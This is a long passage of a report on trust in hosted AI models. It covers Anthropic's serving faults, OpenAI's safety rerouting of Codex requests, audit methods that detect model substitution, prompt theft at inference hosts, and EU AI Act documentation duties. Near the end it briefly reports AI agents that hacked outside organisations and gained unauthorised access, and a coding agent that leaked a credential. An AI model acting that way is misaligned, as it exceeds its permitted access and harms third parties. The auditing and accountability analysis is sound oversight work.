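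A routing error that Anthropic found and fixed also sent Bedrock requests to the wrong servers, and the fix had still not fully reached Bedrock customers 13 days after Anthropic first deployed it. AWS copies each provider's inference software into its own accounts, and the error most likely reached Bedrock this way, though Anthropic does not describe the route. AWS could presumably have withdrawn the model or sent requests elsewhere, but it depended on Anthropic to explain the error. The incident therefore doesn't support the idea that the cloud company can answer for the platform alone.

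Bedrock customers should still hold AWS accountable as the host, and AWS has to install Anthropic's fixes promptly. Since Anthropic cannot see the Bedrock logs, it probably needed AWS's help to calculate the 0.18% figure.

Anthropic's product changes can also affect customers who get the model from another company. Programmers can run Claude Code with a model that AWS or Google serves, and the changelog for 7 April includes them among the users whose default setting Anthropic raised from medium to high. Even if AWS served the model flawlessly, its customers could have got less careful work because of a setting that Anthropic chose.

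Bedrock customers were also less likely to hear about a fault. The September 2025 notices list only Anthropic's own services as affected. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected some Claude Code error messages that had directed cloud customers to its status page, which covers only the services it operates. Unless AWS, their host, warned them separately, Bedrock customers had to learn about the routing error from Anthropic's blog.

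### What the provider owes beyond unchanged weights

Providers are good at noticing when a model fails to answer, because a server can count errors automatically. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced an increase in errors, and six minutes later Anthropic had deployed a fix. "Performance" there meant whether requests succeeded, and a fluent wrong answer looks like any other successful request.

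The provider therefore has to test the live system by sending questions along the same path as customers' requests and recording which server answered. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Such tests would have had the best chance of catching the routing error, since a test on a correctly configured server would have passed. They would have missed the Claude Code changes unless they also went through the public version of Claude Code. In 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly that version.

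Live tests should also compare different kinds of hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and after the 2025 faults observers commented on how difficult this is, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The tests should not require identical answers, because small rounding differences are normal and the software picks words partly at random. Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" but does not set them out in the postmortem.

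One useful standard would compare how often each word comes up on different kinds of chip. Over 1,000 runs of the question about Australia, every kind should produce "Canberra" about 620 times. Comparing only the probabilities that the model computed could miss the TPU fault, because the software lost the word after computing them. The test would also have to run at the batch sizes found in real use.

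Customers also need notice of changes, but a provider cannot announce every adjustment to its servers. Anthropic often makes changes to improve efficiency, according to its August 2025 notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), and hundreds of such notices would bury the important ones. It could reasonably announce changes to the system prompt, the default effort, the reasoning that the model can see and the rules for choosing words. One of the 2025 repairs, the exact search, belongs on that list. Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that this repair might slightly change which words qualify, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

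The Claude Code changelog for the spring of 2026 lists hundreds of items, including minor ones such as a small creature that users could hatch on April Fools' Day, but it omits the deleted reasoning and the limit on length. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing test results that used an older one. Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual releases and a new account on X for explaining product decisions, but it has not promised to announce every change to the system prompt.

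A provider should tell customers about a fault while they can still do something about it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. An early notice also has to be accurate. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that it had rolled out a fix. But the error had affected 16% of those requests in the worst hour, and Anthropic did not finish rolling out the fix to its own services for another week.

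Anthropic offered customers no refund or credit in its 2025 postmortem. In April 2026, it reset the usage limits of all subscribers. That was quick and easy to understand, but it gave the most to people who had nearly used up their allowance that week, regardless of how much they had lost in March. Customers who paid by the token presumably paid more because of the cache bug, and a reset would not refund the extra charges. A fairer remedy would be to use the provider's logs to find the requests that went wrong and credit the customers who made them.

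### The provider as its own investigator

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both accounts, which are more believable because much of what they disclose is embarrassing. Willison welcomed the detail in the 2025 postmortem but observed that Anthropic's reputation for reliable service had suffered. Eight days before that postmortem appeared, a frustrated developer had demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025). Anthropic included percentages and dates in the postmortem.

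Anthropic decided what to investigate, which records to examine and what to publish. Outsiders could check only parts of its account. For the TPU fault, Anthropic gave the engineers who had developed the search method a short program that reproduced the error. For Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation, although the postmortem does not confirm everything in Laurenzo's audit.

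No such check exists for Anthropic's statements about its motives. In 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in 2026 that "we never intentionally degrade our models". The second statement is true of the weights and the API. But Anthropic had knowingly given Claude Code users a default setting that scored slightly lower in its own tests, because it was faster and used less of their allowances. Most users would not care whether the decline came from the model or from a setting.

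Some suspected that Anthropic's real aim in 2026 was to save computing power. Anthropic said the idle-session change would save users time and money, but processing fewer tokens would also reduce the load on its servers, so outsiders cannot easily tell which aim was behind the change. An independent reviewer could compare the dates of the changes with Anthropic's records of server capacity and its internal discussions. Customers have only Anthropic's postmortem. It came after weeks in which some customers had felt "gaslit" by the company's suggestion that nothing was wrong, according to InfoQ's summary of Fortune's reporting.

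## Switching the model behind the name: OpenAI's rerouting and outside audits

Unlike Anthropic's accidental routing error in 2025, OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026 was deliberate. OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to answer some requests from customers who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, its newest coding model at the time.

### Why OpenAI switched models

OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, so the model needed extra safeguards. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for users of its Codex programming agent, one safeguard was software that looked for signs of suspicious hacking and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

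The reasoning is sensible. A program's owner and a thief may use identical words to ask for help finding its security flaws. Refusing every such request would stop the owner too, whereas answering with a weaker model lets the owner carry on and gives the thief less help.

OpenAI acknowledged that the software might sometimes flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security. It expected to switch models for only a "very small portion of traffic" but did not say how many people this would affect. At first, the checks applied largely to whole accounts, so a few suspicious requests might have left a programmer with the weaker model for unrelated work. OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

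To get GPT-5.3-Codex back, users had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access. Companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone and invited users to report mistakes.

### What users could see

On 12 February, a subscriber asked about the switch on the forum Hacker News, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The subscriber reported that Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt different. Detailed logs of a finished response listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". Someone later commented in the thread that the switch had come back even after identity verification.

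These are users' reports, and nobody in the thread established why the switch happened. The subscriber did not describe the work, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's software flagged it by mistake. But the log entry matches OpenAI's explanation that request logs would show the responding model's name.

OpenAI had given some notice. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex said that OpenAI might route risky requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on launch day, warned security professionals that the company's monitors might affect their work, but did not mention a change of model. An on-screen message at the moment of the switch would have been much more useful. At first, only an alpha version of Codex's command-line program had one, though OpenAI promised to add it everywhere within days.

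The missing notice mostly affected honest users who had no reason to check the log. One possible argument for omitting it is that a notice tells attackers which requests the filter catches, but attackers could read the log as easily as anyone else.

The log was informative only because OpenAI filled it in truthfully. The host writes the model's name in each response, so a host that wanted to hide a switch could write the name the customer expected. The name is still worth checking, and the travel agency could have its software compare the name in every response with the one it requested and raise an alarm if they differ.

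OpenAI handles risky requests differently for GPT-5.6, a later model. Codex shows a message that an additional safety check is running and may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. The user can decline and wait. If the check finds the answer isn't safe to provide, the user sees that too. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control."

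This is a clear improvement, because the user now chooses. But the promise covers only this control, so OpenAI could still change models without notice for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. A broader promise to identify the model that produced each response would take OpenAI little effort and would be easier for customers to put in a contract.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

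Customers can check the host's label by comparing the host's answers with those from a trusted copy of the named model. One answer proves very little, since a model can answer the same question differently each time, but if the models are the same, each answer should appear about equally often from both over many tries. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a test of this kind in 2024.

Suppose the genuine model names Lisbon 60% of the time when someone asks for a weekend destination, and a substitute names it 50% of the time. An auditor would need about 385 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of catching a dishonest host and a 5% chance of accusing an honest one.

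A host that switches models only some of the time is much harder to catch. If the host used the substitute for 30% of requests, Lisbon would come up 57% of the time, and the auditor would need about 4,200 answers from each side. The auditor could need fewer with a question that the substitute sometimes answers in a way the genuine model almost never does, because a handful of those answers is strong evidence.

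Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use this idea in a method called IRIS. They ask models for random numbers. Language models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way, for example by favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor collects "random" strings from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from a library of possible substitutes.
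2. Software reduces each string to 179 measurements, such as how often each symbol appears, and learns to tell the models apart.
3. A small trial shows how many questions the audit will need. The auditor fixes that number before contacting the suspect host.
4. The auditor questions the host, decides whether its answers fit the advertised model, and if not, tries to name the substitute.

IRIS can also estimate what share of requests the host sends to the substitute. Suppose a certain kind of string makes up 2% of the genuine model's answers, 62% of the substitute's and 20% of the host's. The host's rate is 18 points above the genuine model's, and a complete switch would put it 60 points above, so the host is using the substitute for about 30% of requests (18/60).

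Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. They mixed real answers to imitate a host that used a substitute model 30% of the time. With 80 questions, IRIS detected the switch in 85% of cases on average and wrongly flagged an honest host in 1.7%. When they left the substitute out of the library, IRIS still detected 78% of switches.

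Those detection rates apply to 218 of the 272 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. In the other 54, the two models were too hard to tell apart reliably, in some cases because they were closely related. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex may well be a pair like that.

A mismatch also does not prove that anyone cheated. Zhang and colleagues compared hosts offering the same open-weight model, and IRIS told the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute this to real differences in how the hosts compress the model and run it on their chips. A customer might want to know about such differences, but they are not the same as selling one model under another's name.

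Some low-cost sellers do substitute models deliberately. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed a fingerprint check. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

IRIS would probably have missed OpenAI's rerouting, though, because a request for random digits does not look like hacking. Unless OpenAI had already flagged the auditor's account, GPT-5.3-Codex would have answered every request and the host would have passed the audit. To detect this kind of switch, an auditor has to send requests that trigger it.

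The developer of an open-weight model can supply the trusted copy itself. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool for comparing other hosts with its own service. An important part of the comparison is tool calls, the structured instructions a model writes to operate other software. A host can load the right weights and still produce malformed tool calls, which would stop a booking assistant, for example, from making bookings. The tool relies on Moonshot's own service being sound, which a sceptic can check by downloading the weights.

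### Auditing a random sample of the computation

A provider can make outside checks much more powerful by committing in advance to the model it will run and then proving, for requests chosen at random, that it used that model. The sample can be small. If a host alters 5% of its answers and an auditor perfectly checks 90 randomly chosen answers, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.95^90, or about 99%. The calculation is the same whether the host answers a thousand requests a day or a billion.

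Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, build an audit on this principle. Earlier researchers had tried to prove every step of a model's computation, which is extremely slow. Exact proofs also run into the problem that the same model gives slightly different numbers on different chips. IMMACULATE instead measures whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its model in a high-precision form, which serves as the reference.
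2. As the server answers each request, it records the scores behind every word choice and sends the user a hash of that record.
3. The auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's, waits for the answers and only then asks for proof.
4. The provider reruns each question on the reference model, making it follow the same word choices, and proves how far the recorded scores were from the reference. The auditor never sees the weights.

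Guo and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities and counted how often they were clearly wrong, meaning that more than 10 percentage points of probability had moved from some words to others:

| Advertised model | Run as promised | Run with cruder 8-bit numbers | Replaced by a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% of word choices | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |

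The check caught at least 42% of individual requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those the host had run with 8-bit numbers. An auditor can make up for a low detection rate by testing many requests. Guo and colleagues suggest about 3,000 audits a day, with an alarm if more than three fail. A host that cheated on a tenth of its requests would then have at least a 30% chance of being caught each day, even if the check recognised only 1% of the altered answers. Its chance of going undetected for 30 days would be at most about 1 in 44,000. They estimate the risk of a false alarm on any one request at below 1 in 100,000, though they had to extrapolate this from a few thousand honest requests.

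The method also covers billing. Providers often charge for reasoning that customers cannot see, and comparing answers cannot reveal overcharging. In IMMACULATE, the proof has to account for every token charged. Guo and colleagues show this mathematically but did not test it separately.

The proof might have caught the TPU fault that made Claude drop the most likely word, because it checks each word choice against the recorded scores.

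With IMMACULATE, recording the scores slowed the servers by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, which is practical only because the auditor requests so few. IMMACULATE does not need hardware attestation on the chips that serve customers, but the prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor.

Its main weakness is that it can miss rare switching. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save it little money. That makes sense for a host trying to cut costs, but OpenAI switched models for safety reasons and expected to do so rarely. If it had switched on one request in a thousand, even a perfect check of 90 random requests would have had less than a 9% chance of finding a switch. As with IRIS, ordinary-looking questions might never have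 triggered the switch.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some providers show customers a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes SUMMARK, a method that hides a mark in that summary. A trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words. If genuine summaries of a certain length usually contain about 90 listed words and a new one of that length contains 60, a different model probably wrote it.

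The provider first has to install the SUMMARK add-on, but the auditor can then work from the published summaries alone. In the main tests, on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it caught on average 97.5% of switches on general questions and over 99.9% on maths and programming, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The marked summaries made little difference to the quality of the answers.

The mark survived deleted words and shuffled sentences. Translating the summary into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. A forger could also train a different model to imitate the marked summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 62.9% of the forgeries.

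A more basic problem is that SUMMARK checks only the summary, not the answer. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the advertised model write the summary. This is plausible, since Anthropic already has a smaller model shorten some of Claude's comments. To check which model wrote the answer, a customer would need further evidence that the same model wrote both.

### When only the maker has a copy

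All of these checks depend on someone knowing what the genuine model is like. With open weights, people can find this out from a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot later change what counts as genuine, because other people have the file.

When a closed model runs on several clouds, customers can at least compare the hosts. If Claude differed between Anthropic's API and Amazon Bedrock, somebody would have to explain why. A match would show that neither host had changed the model on its own, though both could be running the same faulty file from Anthropic.

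A closed model that only its maker serves is the hardest to audit, because no one else has a reference copy. An auditor using IRIS would have to collect the "trusted" answers from the same service being audited. Answers saved on launch day could reveal a later change, but not whether the launch-day model was the one the company had tested for its system card.

IMMACULATE does not solve this on its own. The maker chooses which model to commit to, so it could commit to a cheap one from the start and pass every audit. Outside evaluators could solve much of this problem by asking for the same proofs when they test a model before release. If the test answers and the customers' answers both came with proofs for the same hash, the maker would be selling the model the evaluators had tested. The evaluators would not need to see the weights, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing.

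The maker would still have to agree to all this and change its serving software. A customer can refuse to buy a model without such proofs, but if every frontier model maker declines to provide them, only laws or a very large customer could get them to do so.

### Stolen prompts at independent hosts

Separating the maker from the host makes comparison easier, but it also means that more companies handle customers' prompts. To test how well these companies protect prompts, HD Moore of the security company Dragos planted decoys in about two million prompts (*Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and a fake AWS key that opened nothing of value. If anyone tried to use a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

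Attackers stole prompts from three hosts, none of which knew until researchers told them, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), an article in The Hacker News (the news site, not the forum). The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the thief took every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the host had rejected before a model ran, so the thief was probably copying requests as they arrived. The researchers believe the stolen requests almost certainly included real customers' prompts.

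Some of the stolen requests used Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a host should not store the prompt, but an intruder can still copy the prompt as it comes in.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in, because sellers on a marketplace for cheap inference recorded the requests that passed through their machines. Some of these sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so customers could not be sure that the model received only their instructions. A routing service had also been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, but has since told the researchers that it stopped.

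A Chinese AI lab that Moore did not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese model provider, responded to OpenRouter's report on 24 November. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that MiniMax acknowledged its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of those links. MiniMax said that it had turned the system off on the routes it had identified and found no sign that other parts of the prompts reached third parties.

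OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, in some cases as a precaution. An endpoint is one host's connection for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter and that the company had notified all potentially affected customers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter had not named the three hosts as of 1 December, so businesses that used the service could not look them up.

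*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the host Together AI disclosed a leak caused by its AI coding agent. The agent put a password-like credential into a public code repository. An intruder used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July, which Together AI had kept for software testing.

These incidents do not prove that prompts are safer with a model's maker, since the researchers also saw one large US provider still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. But each additional company is another place where a prompt can leak, and a customer who uses a router may not know how many companies handle the prompt. The travel agency might reasonably accept that risk for questions about museum opening hours but not for passport numbers.

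The agency could also plant its own decoys, such as a fake key in a test prompt. The key costs almost nothing, and any attempt to use it is a sign that someone has read the prompt. This works on a maker's own API as well as a reseller's, and requires neither the host's permission nor a reference copy of the model.

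## Documents owed by law: the EU's Model Documentation Form

Customers can plant a decoy in a prompt without permission, but they depend on the provider for most of what they want to know about a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers to put some of this information in writing. They must provide one set of documents to companies that build on their models and keep a fuller set ready for regulators.

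### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The Act's rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include any model that took more than 10^23 computing operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Frontier language models take far more computing operations than that to train.

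The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives the provider of such a model two documentation duties, besides the copyright policy and the public training-data summary:

- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request;
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.

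Annex XI sets the minimum content of the documents for regulators, and Annex XII does the same for downstream companies. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the provider to give downstream companies details such as the model's intended tasks, licence, number of parameters, maximum input and output sizes, and the type and origin of its training data. Annex XII does not mention test results, but Article 53 also requires the documents to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which is hard to do without test results.

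Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must then evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) also requires a detailed account of the evaluations and their results, but this account is for regulators.

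Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties in Article 53 if they publish the weights and certain other information. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Dates and fines

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models, some of which they may have retired by then. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can now also demand documents, test models and order changes, and its fines can be up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

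The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's copy of Article 53 shows no changes from the Omnibus, so the postponement does not excuse a model provider from its documentation duties.

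### The form, entry by entry

The Act describes the documents in general terms. To make the duty more concrete, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice for the Commission. The code includes a template called the Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter must record all the information listed in the form, though they can use a different layout.

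The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each entry. "Regulators" in this table means the AI Office and national authorities, which have to make their requests through the AI Office:

| Entry | Downstream companies | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name, model name and versions, release dates | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes |
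| Model authenticity | No | A hash of the files, or a web address for a hosted model |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | No | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | AI Office only |
| Number of parameters | A range | Two significant figures for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Distribution channels | Those open to downstream companies | All channels in the EU, with the level of access each one gives |
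| Licence | Its type | A link or copy |
| Other material on offer, such as code or data | Yes | AI Office only |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of product | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration, required hardware and software | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for the main design choices | No | Yes |
| Types of data, categories of source, curation methods | Yes | Yes |
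| How the provider obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
| Amount of data | No | More precise for the AI Office |
| Subjects, regions and languages the data covers | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data and bias | No | Yes |
| Training time and computing operations | No | More precise for the AI Office |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes |
| Computing operations for a benchmark task when the model runs | No | Yes |
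| How the provider measured computing and energy | No | Yes |

The form recommends only 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the entire training process, so even a regulator would need to ask for more before it could judge how a company had trained a frontier model. The highest range for the number of parameters is "more than 1 trillion", so a downstream company can't tell from the form whether a model has two trillion parameters or ten trillion. Annex XII requires "the architecture and number of parameters", so the form seems to require less than the law does.

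The entry on earlier models is more useful. A provider that fine-tuned someone else's model has to name the original, so a downstream company can look up the problems others have found in it.

Model authenticity is the entry most relevant to the problem of switched models, but downstream companies do not receive it. A regulator would also learn little from it about a hosted model, because the form accepts the service's web address as evidence, and the address does not identify which weights produce the answers. The entry would be more useful if it also required a hash for each hosted version.

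The form also has no entry for evaluation results, although regulators should be able to see them under Article 53. For models with systemic risk, the code covers such results in its separate chapter on safety and security.

### Ten years of records and 14 days to answer

Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). They also promise to check the documentation's quality and protect it from unintended alterations.

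The provider is supposed to make the downstream entries available without a request. A company that needs more information can write to a contact address that the provider must publish, and the provider must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. It has to answer only if the company needs the information to understand the model's relevant abilities and limits and to comply with the Act, and it can still protect its trade secrets.

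Downstream companies have a right only to the latest version of the documentation. A company that expects to argue in 2029 about how a model worked in 2026 should therefore save a copy now. The provider will probably still have the 2026 version, but under the code only regulators could ask for it.

### A software company in Lisbon

Suppose a software company in Lisbon sells booking assistants to travel agencies. It builds them on a frontier model that the provider hosts, and the provider has signed the code. On the provider's five duties, the company is in this position:

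| Duty | What the company receives | What it has no clear right to |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data governance | Types of data, broad categories of source, a general account of curation, and the public summary | How the provider got the rights to its data, and how it looked for illegal material |
| Testing before release | Intended uses and, on request, information about relevant abilities and limits | The full evaluation results given to the AI Office |
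| Protection of stored weights | Nothing | The provider's security measures and test results |
| Signed model files | Nothing | A hash or signature |
| Serving the promised model | The model's name, versions and input limits | Proof of which model answered, or a record of faults in the service |

The right to ask questions is probably more useful to the company than the form. The company could ask how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, because a booking assistant reads hotel websites. The provider would have trouble refusing to answer, since this is a limitation of the model that affects the product. It could more easily refuse to say whether a router sent last Tuesday's requests to the wrong servers, because that concerns the running of the service and the documentation duties are about the model.

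An accurate form could have stayed the same throughout Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, because the model itself had not changed.

If the company thinks the provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, it can complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to identify itself, explain its reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. The company can easily prove that a document is missing, but poor security is much harder to prove because the evidence is on the provider's computers. The AI Office can ask for that evidence, though the complaints page contains no promise that the company will see it.

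### When the provider sells its own application

The Act has separate rules for models and for the AI systems built on them. OpenAI provides both GPT-5 and ChatGPT, so it has both sets of duties. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the rules for models still apply when a company puts its own model into its own product.

For the product, OpenAI must tell users they are dealing with AI and put machine-readable marks on generated content. If it offered a version for sorting job applications, it would also have to follow the high-risk rules once they apply.

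CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that, since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone oversees an AI system whose provider also developed the model. For the Lisbon company's assistant, the AI Office oversees the model, while a national authority generally oversees the product. Having one regulator oversee both is sensible when the same provider makes both. If ChatGPT misbehaved, the AI Office could examine the model's documents and the product's settings together, and OpenAI could not refer it to another company for some of the information.

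Customers may receive less documentation, though. Article 53 entitles downstream providers, meaning companies that build a model into their own AI systems, to documentation. When OpenAI builds GPT-5 into ChatGPT, OpenAI is itself the downstream provider. A travel agency that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff is not one, so it gets the public summary and whatever OpenAI chooses to publish, but has no right to the downstream entries. It would gain that right by building its own assistant on the API, even if the model were the same.

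A developer probably still owes the model documentation when another company's cloud platform hosts its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering a model through a cloud service is one way to put it on the market, and a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is the provider. So Anthropic would supply Claude's documentation even if AWS ran the model. CoSAI makes the host accountable for serving the right model, but Articles 53 and 55 put their duties on the model provider and create no separate role for a host.

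### When a customer becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

The Lisbon company would not know the original figure, because that entry on the form goes only to regulators. If it cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on 50 million tokens of travel brochures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10^20 operations. That is roughly 11,000 times too small to make the company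 a provider. It would have to train on more than 500 billion tokens to become one.

The Commission acknowledges that few customers come close to this. A customer that did would have to document only its own changes and new training data under Article 53. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would treat the modified model as having it too, and the customer would also take on the Article 55 duties.

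The threshold is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of danger. A small company could probably train away a model's refusals cheaply, using far less than a third of the original compute, and the result might be more dangerous than a model that someone had spent months training in Portuguese. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", so it can treat such a case differently.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer supplies the examples but the provider holds the weights, which raises the question of who modified the model. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. On that view, the provider could remain answerable under the Act for a version it trained on a customer's examples. CoSAI also makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, a position that is easier to defend when the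 provider runs the training.

A customer can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and a customer sells a product built on the model there anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. The customer would then have to document training it knows nothing about, so it should read the licence before building on the model.

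### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Smaller signatories include Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. The 14-day deadline is in the transparency chapter, so xAI has not promised its customers an answer within that time. It still has to comply with Article 53 and show the Commission how it does so.

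Meta refused to sign any of the code in July 2025, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the wording, since Article 53 does not contain the code's 14-day deadline. But without a deadline, a provider could leave a customer waiting for months and still claim to be cooperating. A company that dislikes the code's method may also propose another.

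Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article of that name. Signing gives a company's customers a published set of promises to compare with what they receive, though it does not prove that the company complies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to use its formal powers when those fell short. The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models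 with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerns the Hugging Face intrusion. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient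 and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said without naming any company that the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

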